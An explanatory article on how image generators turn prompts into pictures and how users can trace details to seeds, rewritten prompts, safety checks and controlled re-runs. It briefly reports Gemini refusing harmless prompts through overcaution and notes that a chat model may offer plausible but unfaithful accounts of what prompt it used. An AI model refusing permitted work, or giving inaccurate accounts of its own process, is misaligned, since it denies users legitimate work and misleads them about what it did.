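# Can a user find out why an image generator made a particular picture?

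## How a prompt becomes an image, and what "why" can ask

An image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Companies and research groups build image generators by training neural networks on very large collections of captioned images, from which the networks learn statistical links between words and how things look. The picture always contains more than the prompt specified, because no description covers every detail. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools.

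Explaining a generated image means saying why it has the features it has. Suppose a user types "a photo of a doctor holding flowers" and gets a picture of a man holding yellow flowers. The user wants to know why the doctor is a man and why the flowers are yellow. Both are unrequested details, meaning features the prompt left open. Two lines of research are relevant. Explainable AI (XAI) looks for ways to give people useful accounts of what AI systems produce, and interpretability research examines the numbers inside a model to find out how it computes its output. Both kinds of research depend on knowing what happens between the prompt and the picture.

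### From words to pixels

Most image generators whose workings are public are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion, the best-known open model, made popular. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still presents this design as the basic one and divides it into a text encoder, a denoising network and a component that converts images between pixels and a compressed form.

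The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the result is always 77 token positions with 768 numbers each, whether the prompt has two words or fifty. The encoder usually comes from an earlier project. Stable Diffusion's developers took theirs from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and left the encoder unchanged while training the denoising network.

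It is unclear how much of the sentence's meaning this grid already contains. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the usual context-rich encodings with a separate code for each word and a tag for its position. The images kept their quality and still matched the text as well, which suggests that the image model does most of the combining of words itself. However, *Lens* (2026), which describes a compact open image model from Microsoft, reports that using a stronger language model as the encoder sped up training and made the pictures follow the prompts more closely. Both results could be right, since a stronger language model may provide better codes for single words. Either way, a user cannot assume that the generator first worked out what "a doctor holding flowers" means and then drew it.

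The program then fills a grid with random-looking numbers, called noise, which contain no doctor and no flowers. A routine computes these numbers from one whole number, the seed, so the same model, prompt, settings and seed give the same image again. A different seed gives a different grid and usually a very different picture. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) remark in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* that two seeds produce "drastically different outputs" even for the same prompt. Changing the seed can change the doctor from a man to a woman, although a seed such as 41 has no connection with men. The seed affects the picture only because it determines the noise that the trained network works from.

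The grid holds a compressed form of the image instead of its pixels. Rombach and colleagues moved the whole process to this form to save computing time. They first trained one network to compress an image into a smaller grid and another to restore it with little noticeable loss. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion compresses it to 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, or 16,384 in total, a forty-eighth as many. The denoising network works only on this small grid.

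To train that network, engineers take a captioned image in its compressed form, add random noise, and have the network guess the noise. In symbols, training minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the added noise, z_t the noisy grid, t the position on the scale from clean to noisy, τ(y) the encoded caption and ε_θ the network's guess. The formula has no term for taste or intention. A network gets good at the task by learning what pictures with a given caption tend to look like, since that is what allows it to tell content from noise.

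To make a new image, the program runs the same network on pure noise. The network estimates the noise, and the program removes part of it and feeds the slightly cleaner grid back in. Each pass is called a denoising step. Lens uses 20 steps by default, and a faster version uses four. The network uses the prompt at every step. In many generators it does this through cross-attention, which lets each region of the forming image draw information from the prompt's words. Hertz and colleagues observed that the structure of the picture takes shape in the early steps, so the doctor's place in the frame depends on what happened while the grid still looked like static.

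One more ingredient decides how closely the picture sticks to the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had the training program withhold the caption some of the time, so that a single network also learned to guess noise without one. During generation the program makes both guesses at each step and combines them:

guided guess = (1 + w) × (guess with prompt) − w × (guess without prompt)

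When w is zero, this is the ordinary guess. A larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. If the network's guess for a cell is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, a w of 4 gives 1.3. Software usually gives the setting as 1 + w, and by that convention Lens's default of 5.0 corresponds to this example.

Guidance improves image quality but reduces variety. In a toy case with three clusters of points, Ho and Salimans show that stronger guidance pushes each cluster's samples away from the other clusters and packs them into smaller regions. By the same logic, a high guidance setting should favour the most recognisable kind of doctor picture, and if the training pictures of doctors mostly showed men, women might become even rarer in the output. This is an inference from the mechanism, and Ho and Salimans did not measure it.

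After the last step a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels in a single pass.

It is uncertain how far this description fits the big commercial products. OpenAI described the generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers safety and does not explain how the newer model generates images. An autoregressive model also combines chance with training, since the program usually picks each piece at random from the options to which the network assigns a high probability.

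### The language model in front

In current products, the prompt seldom goes straight to the image model. In Lens, a system that outsiders can study, a separate language model (GPT-5.5 by default) first rewrites the user's request as a longer, more detailed prompt. The Microsoft team calls this standard practice in modern systems. The team trained Lens on about 800 million images with machine-written captions that average 109 words, while "a photo of a doctor holding flowers" has seven, so the rewriting adds specifics to bring the prompt closer to the length of those captions. If the longer prompt mentions a middle-aged man and a bunch of yellow tulips, the image model followed its instructions, and the user's two questions become questions about that text.

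The language model in ChatGPT has a larger part. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, it determines when to call the image generator and whether to make a new picture or edit one already in the conversation, and it automatically revises the prompt. The April 2026 system card describes a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning, live web search and other tools before the drawing starts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Google's Nano Banana Pro shares this ability, and that OpenAI was reserving the extended version for paying subscribers. A tutorial for Google's Nano Banana 2, *Developer Guide* (2026), describes a feature that retrieves real images from the web and uses them as visual context, so a photograph the user never saw may have supplied the flowers. Users can also shape the next image with sketches, reference photos and comments placed directly on an image, according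 to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

Safety measures can also change what a picture shows. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts its staff had written to provoke forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged that, before any filtering, 22.0% of the images from the standard mode broke the company's rules, against 6.7% from the thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the gap to training the thinking model to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. A request for a doctor with flowers would presumably be unaffected, but a picture can differ from the request because of a policy that the user never sees applied.

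### Yellow rather than what?

A complete answer to "why this image?" would have to list every stage of the process, the training pictures, the seed and the billions of numbers that make up the networks, and hardly anyone who asks wants all of that.

Why-questions usually carry an unspoken comparison. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated this in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than anything else. Garfinkel concluded that what people explain is "a state of affairs together with a definite space of alternatives". Arora and Sarkar quote this remark in *On the Injunction of XAIxArt* (2023), a paper on explainable AI for the arts.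 They add that it is often unclear whether the thing to explain is the technique, AI systems in general or the individual work, and they doubt that explanation is the right thing to demand of art. Garfinkel's point still helps a user with a more ordinary problem, such as wanting different flowers in a picture.

Bas van Fraassen formalized the idea in *The Scientific Image* (1980). In his analysis, a why-question has a topic (the flowers are yellow), a contrast class (they might have been red or white) and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of answer would count. Peter Lipton added in "Contrastive Explanation" (1990) that a causal explanation of why one thing happened rather than another must include a cause of the first that has no counterpart for the second.

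Under Lipton's rule, the explanation for the yellow flowers depends on what they are being contrasted with. If someone asks why there are yellow flowers rather than no flowers, the answer is that the prompt contained the word "flowers". That word can't explain why they are yellow here when the same prompt gave red ones a minute ago, since both runs had it. If the image model received identical text and settings both times, the difference is the seed. If the language model rewrote the prompt differently the second time, the difference may be a phrase. Someone might also ask why the flowers are yellow rather than red in this one picture, with no other run to compare. A revised prompt that mentions sunflowers would answer that. If no text anywhere mentions a colour, the answer lies in how this particular noise interacted with everything the network had learned, and there may be no short way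 to say it. It may still be possible to say what would have made the flowers red, and for many purposes that counterfactual is enough.

"Why a man?" can be a question about one picture or about a tendency across many. Suppose the user runs the prompt twenty times and eighteen of the doctors are men. The seed explains why the third picture shows a woman and the fourth a man, but it cannot explain why most of the doctors are men, because the seed changed from run to run. An explanation of the tendency has to cite something that all the runs shared, such as the training pictures, the guidance setting or the way the language model usually rewrites prompts. A user who has seen only one picture may well be asking about the tendency, but one picture is almost no evidence that the tendency exists.

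Tim Miller, who reviewed the philosophy and psychology of explanation for AI researchers in 2019, concluded that people routinely ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative, and expect an answer that selects one or two causes. A true answer can therefore fail to address what the person wanted to know. If a user asks why a picture shows a man, replying that the prompt said "doctor" explains why it doesn't show a horse, but the user may have wanted to know why it doesn't show a woman.

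### Causes, purposes and justifications

Two people can agree on the contrast and still misunderstand each other because they want different kinds of answer. Van Fraassen's relevance relation specifies which kind is wanted. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want the mechanism, which is that the heart pumps it, or the purpose, which is to bring oxygen to the tissues. Both are good answers.

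A user who asks why the picture contains yellow may want to know its cause, its purpose or its justification. The cause is whatever produced the yellow, such as a word in the revised prompt, a retrieved photograph or the noise. The purpose is what the yellow was for, such as making the picture cheerful. A justification is a reason to think the choice was good, or at least defensible. The picture may show a man because most training images with "doctor" in their captions showed men. That would explain the result without making it right, and a critic could accept the explanation and object to the very pattern it describes. Someone else might defend the picture by saying that a man is a fair reading of a prompt that didn't specify the doctor's gender. That may be a sound justification, but it doesn't explain how the man got there.

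People disagree about whether a generator can have purposes or reasons at all. A reason here is a consideration that someone takes to count in favour of doing something. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe described intentional actions as those to which a special sense of "why?" applies, one that asks for such a reason. The denoising loop seems to involve no such reasons. The network predicts noise and the program subtracts it, but nothing at any step compares yellow with red and prefers yellow. On this view, a generated image has causes but no reasons, and asking what the yellow was for is like asking what the frost pattern on a window is for.

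The frost comparison is not quite right, because training selects some outputs over others. After Lens's initial training, the Microsoft team had it produce 24 images for each of a batch of prompts, had another model score them against written criteria, and adjusted Lens towards the images that scored well. If cheerful flowers scored well, Lens may produce them now partly for that reason, much as animals have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive. Biologists call this kind of effect a function. But a heart has no reasons either, and someone who holds the causes-only view can accept that the flowers have a function while attributing any actual purpose to the people who wrote the criteria.

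The view is harder to defend for systems that plan in text. Suppose that before drawing, a system writes that the flowers should be yellow to give the scene a hopeful mood. This sentence goes into the prompt, and the picture has yellow flowers. The sentence gives a consideration in favour of yellow, and the flowers are yellow because of it. If the user had mentioned a funeral, the sentence would probably have been different, and so would the flowers. This is a large part of what people look for when they credit someone else with a reason. Whether the system understands or cares about hopefulness can seem a separate matter.

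Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) argues that a reason explains an act only if it was among the act's causes, a condition that matters to both camps. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. By that standard, the sentence about mood does not explain the yellow flowers if the image model would have drawn them without it. Researchers can test whether such reasoning text affects the picture. Even if it does, a sceptic can reply that the sentence is itself just a likely continuation of the user's words, produced by another network with causes and no reasons, so the same problem arises one stage earlier. Plans also cover only some details of a picture. A plan may provide something like a reason for the yellow but none for the fold of the petals or the shape of the doctor's left ear, which have only causes.

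### Faithful and merely plausible answers

Davidson's condition has a counterpart for explanations. A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the output, while a merely plausible one sounds convincing but may describe a process that never took place. A chatbot that has just made the picture might answer "why yellow?" by saying that yellow suggests hope and recovery. That is a sensible comment on flowers and hospitals, but it is a faithful explanation of this image only if some such idea, in the plan or the revised prompt, made the flowers yellow. The user cannot tell from the answer whether it did. A faithful explanation can also be unsatisfying. "The seed was 41, and with 42 they come out red" can be accurate without helping the user understand why the flowers are yellow.

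Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires evidence about the system, and the available evidence depends on who is asking. In the table, "developer" means the company that trained the models and runs the product.

| What there is to inspect | Developer | Researcher with open weights | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that reached the image model | Yes | Yes | In some products |
| Seed | Yes | Yes | In some products |
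| Activations (the numbers a model computes internally while it makes an image) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training images | Yes | Only if the developer released them | No |
| Web searches and safety checks | Yes | Only those the researcher runs | In part, at most |

A developer can in principle record everything in the first column, but a record of several billion activations does not by itself answer "why yellow?".

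The researcher's access depends on open weights, meaning that the developer has published the trained network for anyone to download. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that lets researchers read and overwrite the numbers in the text encoder, the denoising network, the half-finished grids and the decoder, at a denoising step they choose. The toolkit also logs each run's seed and exact model version so that others can repeat it. Open weights do not include a record of how the model was trained. The training set for Lens, for example, contains private images. Lens also uses a commercial model as its default prompt rewriter, although the team got good results with an open one too.

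The ordinary user has the prompt, the picture and whatever else the product displays. The options OpenAI documents for its image tool, for models up to the 2.5 series, cover size, quality, file format, compression, background and the choice between a new image and an edit, but not the seed. Programmers who pay to use the models through OpenAI's API also receive the revised prompt. They can call the image model directly, with no conversational model in between, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*.

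## Recovering what the generator was actually told

The easiest check is to read the text the image model received, since the doctor's flowers may be yellow because the prompt was rewritten. This takes no knowledge of neural networks, but it is only possible if the product shows the text.

### The revised prompt

Developers who use OpenAI's image tool can read the automatic rewrite of their prompt in a field of the response called "revised_prompt". In the company's example, a developer asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt adds that both animals are "cute and friendly, depicted in a warm, heartwarming style". The original doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf, but the revised prompt puts it on the otter, so a developer can see from that field why the cat has no scarf.

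Some rewriting is hard to avoid. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which presents an open image system, describes its rewriter as a translator of the user's intent and gives the example of a user who writes "add a title" without supplying the wording. Some part of the system then has to make up the title. If the rewriter does, the revised prompt shows where the words in the picture came from.

ChatGPT users get less information than developers do. OpenAI's help page, *Images in ChatGPT*, explains how to edit, save and share pictures but doesn't describe a way to view the revised prompt. On a phone, users can share an image's prompt as a link so that someone else can make their own version, but the page doesn't say whether the link contains the user's original prompt or the revised one.

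A user can also ask the chat model for the prompt it used. The Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide*, written for an earlier image model in ChatGPT, suggests doing this when a picture disappoints and checking the prompt for misplaced emphasis. This may work if the prompt is still in the chat model's context. If it isn't, the model may write something that only resembles the prompt, and the user has no original to compare it with. Paying for API access helps only partly, because sending the same request through the API produces a new picture and returns the revised prompt for that one.

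### Earlier turns, edits and web pages

The latest message in a chat may be only a small part of the request. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer follows up a picture of a cat and an otter with "Now make it look realistic", so the system has to get the animals from the earlier turn. Less obvious details can carry over too. Someone who makes a sunny birthday card and then asks for a doctor holding flowers may get flowers that would suit the card. The Prompt Engineering Guide recommends a new chat for each unrelated picture because the model draws on images it made earlier in the same chat.

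The system may also have edited an old picture when the user expected a new one. The flowers may then be yellow because they were yellow in the old picture, and the user needs to ask about that picture instead. OpenAI warns that selections in ChatGPT's editor are not always precise and that changes may extend beyond the selected area, so a request to fix the doctor's hand could alter the petals.

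ChatGPT's thinking mode can search the web, which brings in material from outside the conversation. This is unlikely to matter for a picture of a generic doctor, but it matters a great deal for a picture that contains facts. If a chart of this week's weather shows rain on Thursday, the user needs to know which web page the forecast came from.

### Safety checks

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks at three points. A language model screens the request before it goes to the image generator. A separate monitoring model then checks all the text and images going in, and examines the finished picture before the user sees it. These checks can block a picture, but they can't change its details, such as the color of its flowers. They do affect which pictures people see, because someone who keeps trying after a block sees only the attempts that passed.

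Other safety measures change the content. When ChatGPT's thinking mode turns an unsafe request into a safe one, the user may receive a milder picture than the one they asked for. Test results for the 2.5 series suggest that this could be common among risky requests. OpenAI again used prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, 21.9% to a block and 1.09% to a forbidden picture that got through. The system blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, while 87.7% of the hateful ones produced a safe picture. OpenAI does not report how many of the safe pictures departed from the request, so the results don't prove that such changes are common.

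Whether a user could detect that unsafe content was toned down depends on which component did it. The rewriter in *Boogu-Image-0.1* removes such content from the prompt before the image model receives it, so anyone who can read both versions can see what it took out. If the image model itself has learned to draw a milder scene, comparing the prompts won't reveal the change.

### What Google and Midjourney disclose

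Google's current image models, known as Nano Banana, go through a "thinking" stage on complex prompts. *Nano Banana image generation*, Google's guide for developers, explains that developers can't disable this stage, although they can reduce it on some models. The model generates up to two interim images to test the composition. Developers can retrieve these images and a summary of the model's thoughts, so they might discover that the flowers were red in an earlier draft, but the summary may not correctly explain the change to yellow. People using an app built on these models see the thoughts only if the app's developer chose to display them.

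When developers turn on web search, Google returns links to the pages the model drew on. Developers who use the image search feature must also display Google's search suggestions in their apps, so users can at least see that a search took place.

Google used to give developers a rewritten prompt as well. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* covers Imagen, a family of models that Google has since shut down. Rewriting was on by default and developers could turn it off, but the service returned the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. In Google's example, a request for two paintings of a raccoon in formal clothes produced a separate rewrite for each. One put the raccoon in a "finely tailored tuxedo" and the other in a suit with a black jacket. Anyone who read both rewrites could have explained the difference in clothing without knowing the seeds.

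Midjourney, a subscription image service, lets users control many of the inputs. Its *Parameter List* includes the seed, reference images, things to leave out and a "stylize" setting for the amount of artistic flair. Users type these after the prompt, so they can reread most of what they asked for.

Users may forget about personalization. Midjourney turned it on by default with version 7 of its model, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney launches v7 image model with draft mode for faster iteration*. Before using that version, people had to go through 200 pairs of images and choose the ones they preferred. Someone who kept choosing warm colours might therefore get yellow flowers from the same prompt that gave a friend blue ones.

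Midjourney can also write the prompt itself. In voice mode, it composes text prompts from what the user says aloud, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. *AI Image Generation*, a guide to the service, reports that a newer Thinking Mode, which Midjourney put on its test site in October 2026, checks a picture against the prompt and runs the job again. The picture the user keeps may therefore be a second attempt.

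### DALL-E 3 and the ducks

DALL-E 3, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, is the best-documented case of compulsory prompt rewriting. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* says the rewriting was meant to prompt the image model more effectively and to make requests comply with the company's rules. This included removing the names of public figures. A user who asked for a particular politician and got a stranger might have thought the model was bad at faces, when it had never received the name.

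A programmer described a more harmless case in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *For Dalle-3 API users. Automatic prompt modification is a deep rabbit hole!*. The prompt was "images of ducks", and the response contained a revised prompt of more than 90 words. It put the ducks on a lake or pond with reeds and sparkling sunlight, some preening and others playing, and called them "charming waterfowls".

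On its *Prompt transformation* page, Microsoft told customers using DALL-E 3 through its Azure cloud service that they could not disable or customize the rewriting. Microsoft retired the model in March 2026. An earlier version of the page, *What is prompt transformation?*, suggested ending the prompt with a request that the rewriter, which still ran, add no detail and use the text as it was. *DEsignBench* (2023), a study of DALL-E 3's design abilities, recommended making a similar request in ChatGPT when changing a few words at a time.

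*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,893 people in which that approach worked only partly. Each participant had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture, using DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with the usual rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. The instruction greatly reduced rewriting but did not eliminate it. The researchers used software to measure how closely the results matched the target. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2, but the usual rewriting removed 58% of the improvement.

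The participants did not know that a language model might be changing their prompts. If someone replaced one word and got a very different picture, they could not tell whether their word or the rewriter was responsible. *Boogu-Image-0.1* presents a design under which rewriting "can only help and never hurt". Its rewriter is newer and is meant to add only what the request needs, so the 2023 result may not apply to it. But added detail easily does harm when the task is to reproduce a specific picture, and much the same is true when a user already has a clear picture in mind.

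### People in the pictures

The rewriter for DALL-E 3 also affected who appeared in pictures. The Decoder published instructions that OpenAI had given the rewriter, including a rule that people of a given occupation "should not be the same gender or race". If a user asked for a doctor and the revised prompt specified a woman, the user could have traced the woman to the revised prompt, and the reason for specifying a gender to OpenAI's rule. According to *DEsignBench*, ChatGPT at that time wrote four prompts and made four images per request, so under this rule a set could include both men and women.

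Google had a similar aim for its chatbot Gemini, and its attempt drew complaints in February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that Gemini apparently refused to make images of white people. Google paused the feature within weeks of its launch, according to Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

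Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts. He denied that Google had meant the model to refuse images of any particular group.

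This explains the general pattern fairly well, but it doesn't identify the stage at which the change happened. "Tuning" could mean further training of the image model, instructions to a language model or changes to each prompt, and Raghavan didn't specify which. The revised prompt would have shown whether Gemini had rewritten a request for Vikings to ask for a range of ethnicities, but it would have looked ordinary if the image model had learned to vary people's appearance on its own.

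### What the text can settle

If "yellow tulips" appears in the revised prompt but not in the user's prompt, the added phrase is probably why the flowers are yellow. For most purposes that is enough, since the user can ask for red tulips next time. But the flowers might have come out yellow anyway, and only a run without the phrase could show whether it made the difference.

The text doesn't show why the rewriter chose yellow. The programmer who wrote about the ducks also sent "images of toys" to DALL-E 3 three times and got three different paragraphs. All three included toy blocks, but only one had a beach ball and only one had an astronaut. The blocks may reflect a strong association between toys and blocks in the language model. The astronaut looks more like chance and may have little further explanation.

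Many details of a picture are in neither text. The paragraph about ducks, for example, doesn't specify how many there are or which way they face. The effect of a vague phrase is harder to judge. If the otter in OpenAI's example came out smiling, the word "friendly" would be a likely cause, even though neither prompt mentions a smile.

A user who wants to know where a detail came from can start with what is on the screen and leave the slower checks for later:

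1. Reread the prompt and the rest of the chat, including any uploaded images, and look for anything that suggests the detail.
2. Check whether the system edited an earlier picture. If the detail was already there, the question is about that picture.
3. Look at settings that carry over between requests, such as a Midjourney personalization profile.
4. Read the revised prompt if the product provides it. Look for phrases that imply the detail as well as ones that name it.
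5. Open any web sources or summaries of the system's thinking.
6. If the picture leaves out or softens something that the prompt clearly asked for, consider whether a safety measure changed the request.
7. If there is still no answer, ask the chat model what prompt it used and treat the reply as a lead to check. Then try the original words in a new chat. If the detail disappears, the old conversation may have supplied it, but one new picture can't rule out chance.

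## Re-running the generator with one thing changed

A user who suspects that the word "doctor" led the generator to draw a man can run the prompt again without that word. The new picture supports a counterfactual, which is a statement of what would have come out if one thing had been different. The user doesn't need to see inside the model but has to keep everything else the same, which takes more care than it seems.

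### Setting up the comparison

The model must stay the same, and so must settings such as image size, guidance strength and personalization. A company can update a model without changing its name, so OpenAI's *gpt image 2*, a reference page for programmers, lists a dated version from April 2026 that should keep behaving consistently. If the product rewrites prompts, the investigator should send the finished prompt straight to the image model where possible, because otherwise changing one word in the request could lead the rewriter to change many others.

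"Person", a neutral-looking substitute for "doctor", has a slight gender bias of its own. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared five ways of wording the same prompts and found that "person" gave somewhat more women than average, while "individual" gave more men. The effects were small, but the test shows what "doctor" does compared with "person", and another substitute might give a different answer.

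The user should run both prompts on the same list of seeds. If the seed changes along with the word, most of the difference between the two pictures may come from the seed. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) tested this with 1,000 prompts, changing either the seed or a single style term. Changing the seed altered the picture more than changing the style term did, on every measure of similarity.

Someone then has to label the pictures, ideally without knowing which prompt made them, since a person who expects doctors to be male may see men in ambiguous cases. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid the prompts from twelve human raters and shuffled the images in their study of stereotypes, *IMPLICIT-Bench*. Hiding the prompt works less well for pictures of doctors, because a white coat reveals it, though cropping each picture to the face would help. Automatic labelling is quicker but makes odd mistakes.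 When Dai and colleagues asked for a picture of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies, two AI judges rated it as strongly stereotypical, apparently because of the trophies, but the human raters did not.

### Forty pairs of pictures

Suppose an investigator runs "a photo of a doctor holding flowers" and "a photo of a person holding flowers" on the same 40 seeds. All the figures in this example are invented. "Doctor" gives a man in 31 images and "person" gives a man in 12. Pairing the images by seed produces these counts:

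| | "Person" gives a man | "Person" gives no man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" gives a man | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| "Doctor" gives no man | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The effect of the word is the difference between the two rates:

31/40 − 12/40 = 77.5% − 30% = 47.5 percentage points

The 17 seeds that gave the same answer under both prompts cancel out, so (21 − 2)/40 gives the same result.

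Forty seeds is a small sample, so the difference needs a margin of error. Each seed scores +1 if only "doctor" produced a man, −1 if only "person" did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 19/40, or 0.475, and the average squared score is 23/40, or 0.575. The variance is therefore 0.575 − 0.475² ≈ 0.349, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.591. Dividing by √40 gives a standard error of about 0.093. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average, from about 29 to 66 percentage points.

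The true effect could be much smaller or larger than 47.5 points, but it is very unlikely to be zero. If the two words produced pictures of men equally often, each of the 23 seeds that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 21 to 2 would then happen about once in 15,000 experiments.

### From many pictures to one

The 47.5-point difference measures how much more often the model draws men for "doctor" than for "person", but a user with one picture of a male doctor wants to know whether that picture would have shown a man without the word "doctor". Of the 31 seeds that gave a male doctor, 21 (68%) gave no man when "doctor" was changed to "person", so those men depended on the word, while the other ten seeds gave a man either way. With so few pictures, the share over a much longer list of seeds could plausibly be anywhere between 50% and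 81%.

A user who knows the seed doesn't need a percentage, because they can check whether the other picture made from that seed shows a man. The 68% applies to someone who knows only that a picture came from this prompt and shows a man.

Without a seed control, the investigator can still run each prompt 40 times and compare the rates. The margin of error hardly changes, with an interval from 28 to 67 points. But the pictures no longer come in pairs, so the investigator can't tell exactly how many men depended on the word. Even if the two rates are exactly right, it could be anywhere from 19 to 28 of the 31 male doctors, or 61% to 90%. The number is 19 if the seeds that give men under the two prompts overlap as much as possible, and 28 if they overlap as little as possible. The investigator also couldn't tell which pictures depended on the word.

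### What can go wrong

Changing one word can alter the whole picture. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used four models that anyone can download to make matched pairs of pictures of people in 20 occupations. Each pair started from the same noise, and the prompts differed only in "man" or "woman". The researchers told a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to describe each picture without inferring the person's gender. They fixed their list of features before comparing the men with the women, so that they couldn't pick features that happened to differ.

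The men were more often doing the job, and the women were more often idle or posing. Men had more tools, watches and glasses. Women looked younger on average in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and model. A male hairdresser could appear in a barbershop. In an earlier experiment with 1,000 seeds, *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) likewise found that neutral, masculine and feminine versions of a caption about falling balloons produced scenes with different objects.

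If "doctor" becomes "person" in the prompt and the flowers turn from yellow to pink, that doesn't show that the model associates doctors with yellow flowers. The new picture may have a garden where the old one had a hospital corridor, and pink may suit the garden. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which examined edited faces and brain scans, concluded that changing the text alone is a poor way to make counterfactual images because unrelated attributes tend to change too.

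A word's effect can also depend on the words around it. When Chakraborty and colleagues left out the occupation and asked for plain portraits, the difference in what men and women were doing disappeared, although the women still looked younger. Results from one model also didn't carry over well to another. All four showed the same general pattern, but the occupations with the largest gaps differed between models.

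Rewording a prompt can change the picture even when the meaning stays the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found a similar effect in a language model answering 919 medical questions. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure isn't good evidence of bias by itself. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless edit of similar length. They didn't test image generators, but the precaution makes sense there too.

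In the doctor example, the harmless edit could be replacing "photo" with "picture". Suppose, again with an invented figure, that this removes 7 of the 31 men. Then some of the 21 men who disappeared along with "doctor" may have disappeared because any edit would have disturbed the picture, not because of anything the model had learned about doctors. This problem affects the 47.5-point difference less, because an edit that merely reshuffles the pictures will also turn some women into men, leaving the overall share of men about the same.

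The test can also miss a cause when either of two causes would have been enough. If the prompt is "a bearded doctor holding flowers", the model may still draw a man without "bearded" because of "doctor", and without "doctor" because of "bearded". Removing one word at a time would suggest that neither matters. The investigator has to remove both words to see their effect.

The seed may explain a picture, but knowing this doesn't help the user predict the next one or write a better prompt. A small experiment in *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) makes this explanation slightly more precise. Researchers switched seeds partway through generation and found that the starting noise largely determined the content, while the random noise that some programs add at later steps had no visible effect.

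An explanation that mentions the seed is more useful if the seed has similar effects on many prompts. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) found such effects in Stable Diffusion, where some seeds tend to put objects in particular parts of the frame. In one comparison, seed 50 gave 14 correct images out of 16, while seed 23 gave only three. With seed 23, objects often came out very small or failed to appear properly. Knowing this could help a user whose flowers are missing, since the same seed is likely to cause problems again.

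### Which products let users set a seed

Users can set the seed on downloadable models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image, and on Midjourney, where it can be any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295. Midjourney's *Seeds* recommends keeping the seed fixed when testing parts of a prompt. It describes seeds as "99% identical" in version 8.1, so it is worth first running the unchanged prompt twice with the same seed to see how much the picture varies by itself. Adobe offers seeds to programmers who use its Firefly generator, and its *Understanding Firefly API Seeds* presents them as a way to get similar images from separate requests.

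OpenAI's documented options for its image tool don't include a seed. When Dai and colleagues tested GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, they used seed numbers only to vary their requests, while on the open models the numbers controlled the noise. People using these products generally have to compare rates by running each prompt many times, in a new chat each time, and keeping every picture with its prompt. A prompt-history tool can make this record-keeping easier. With only ten pictures per prompt, the margin of error at the rates in the doctor example would be about 38 percentage points either way.

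### Details the prompt left open

Running the same prompt many times shows how a model usually fills in what the user didn't specify. *IMPLICIT-Bench* does this for stereotypes. Each of its 1,831 scenes has a neutral prompt, such as "A mover helping with relocation", and two more specific versions, which in this case ask for a man or a woman. Dai and colleagues made three images per prompt with Qwen-Image and had an AI judge decide which attribute each image showed, if either.

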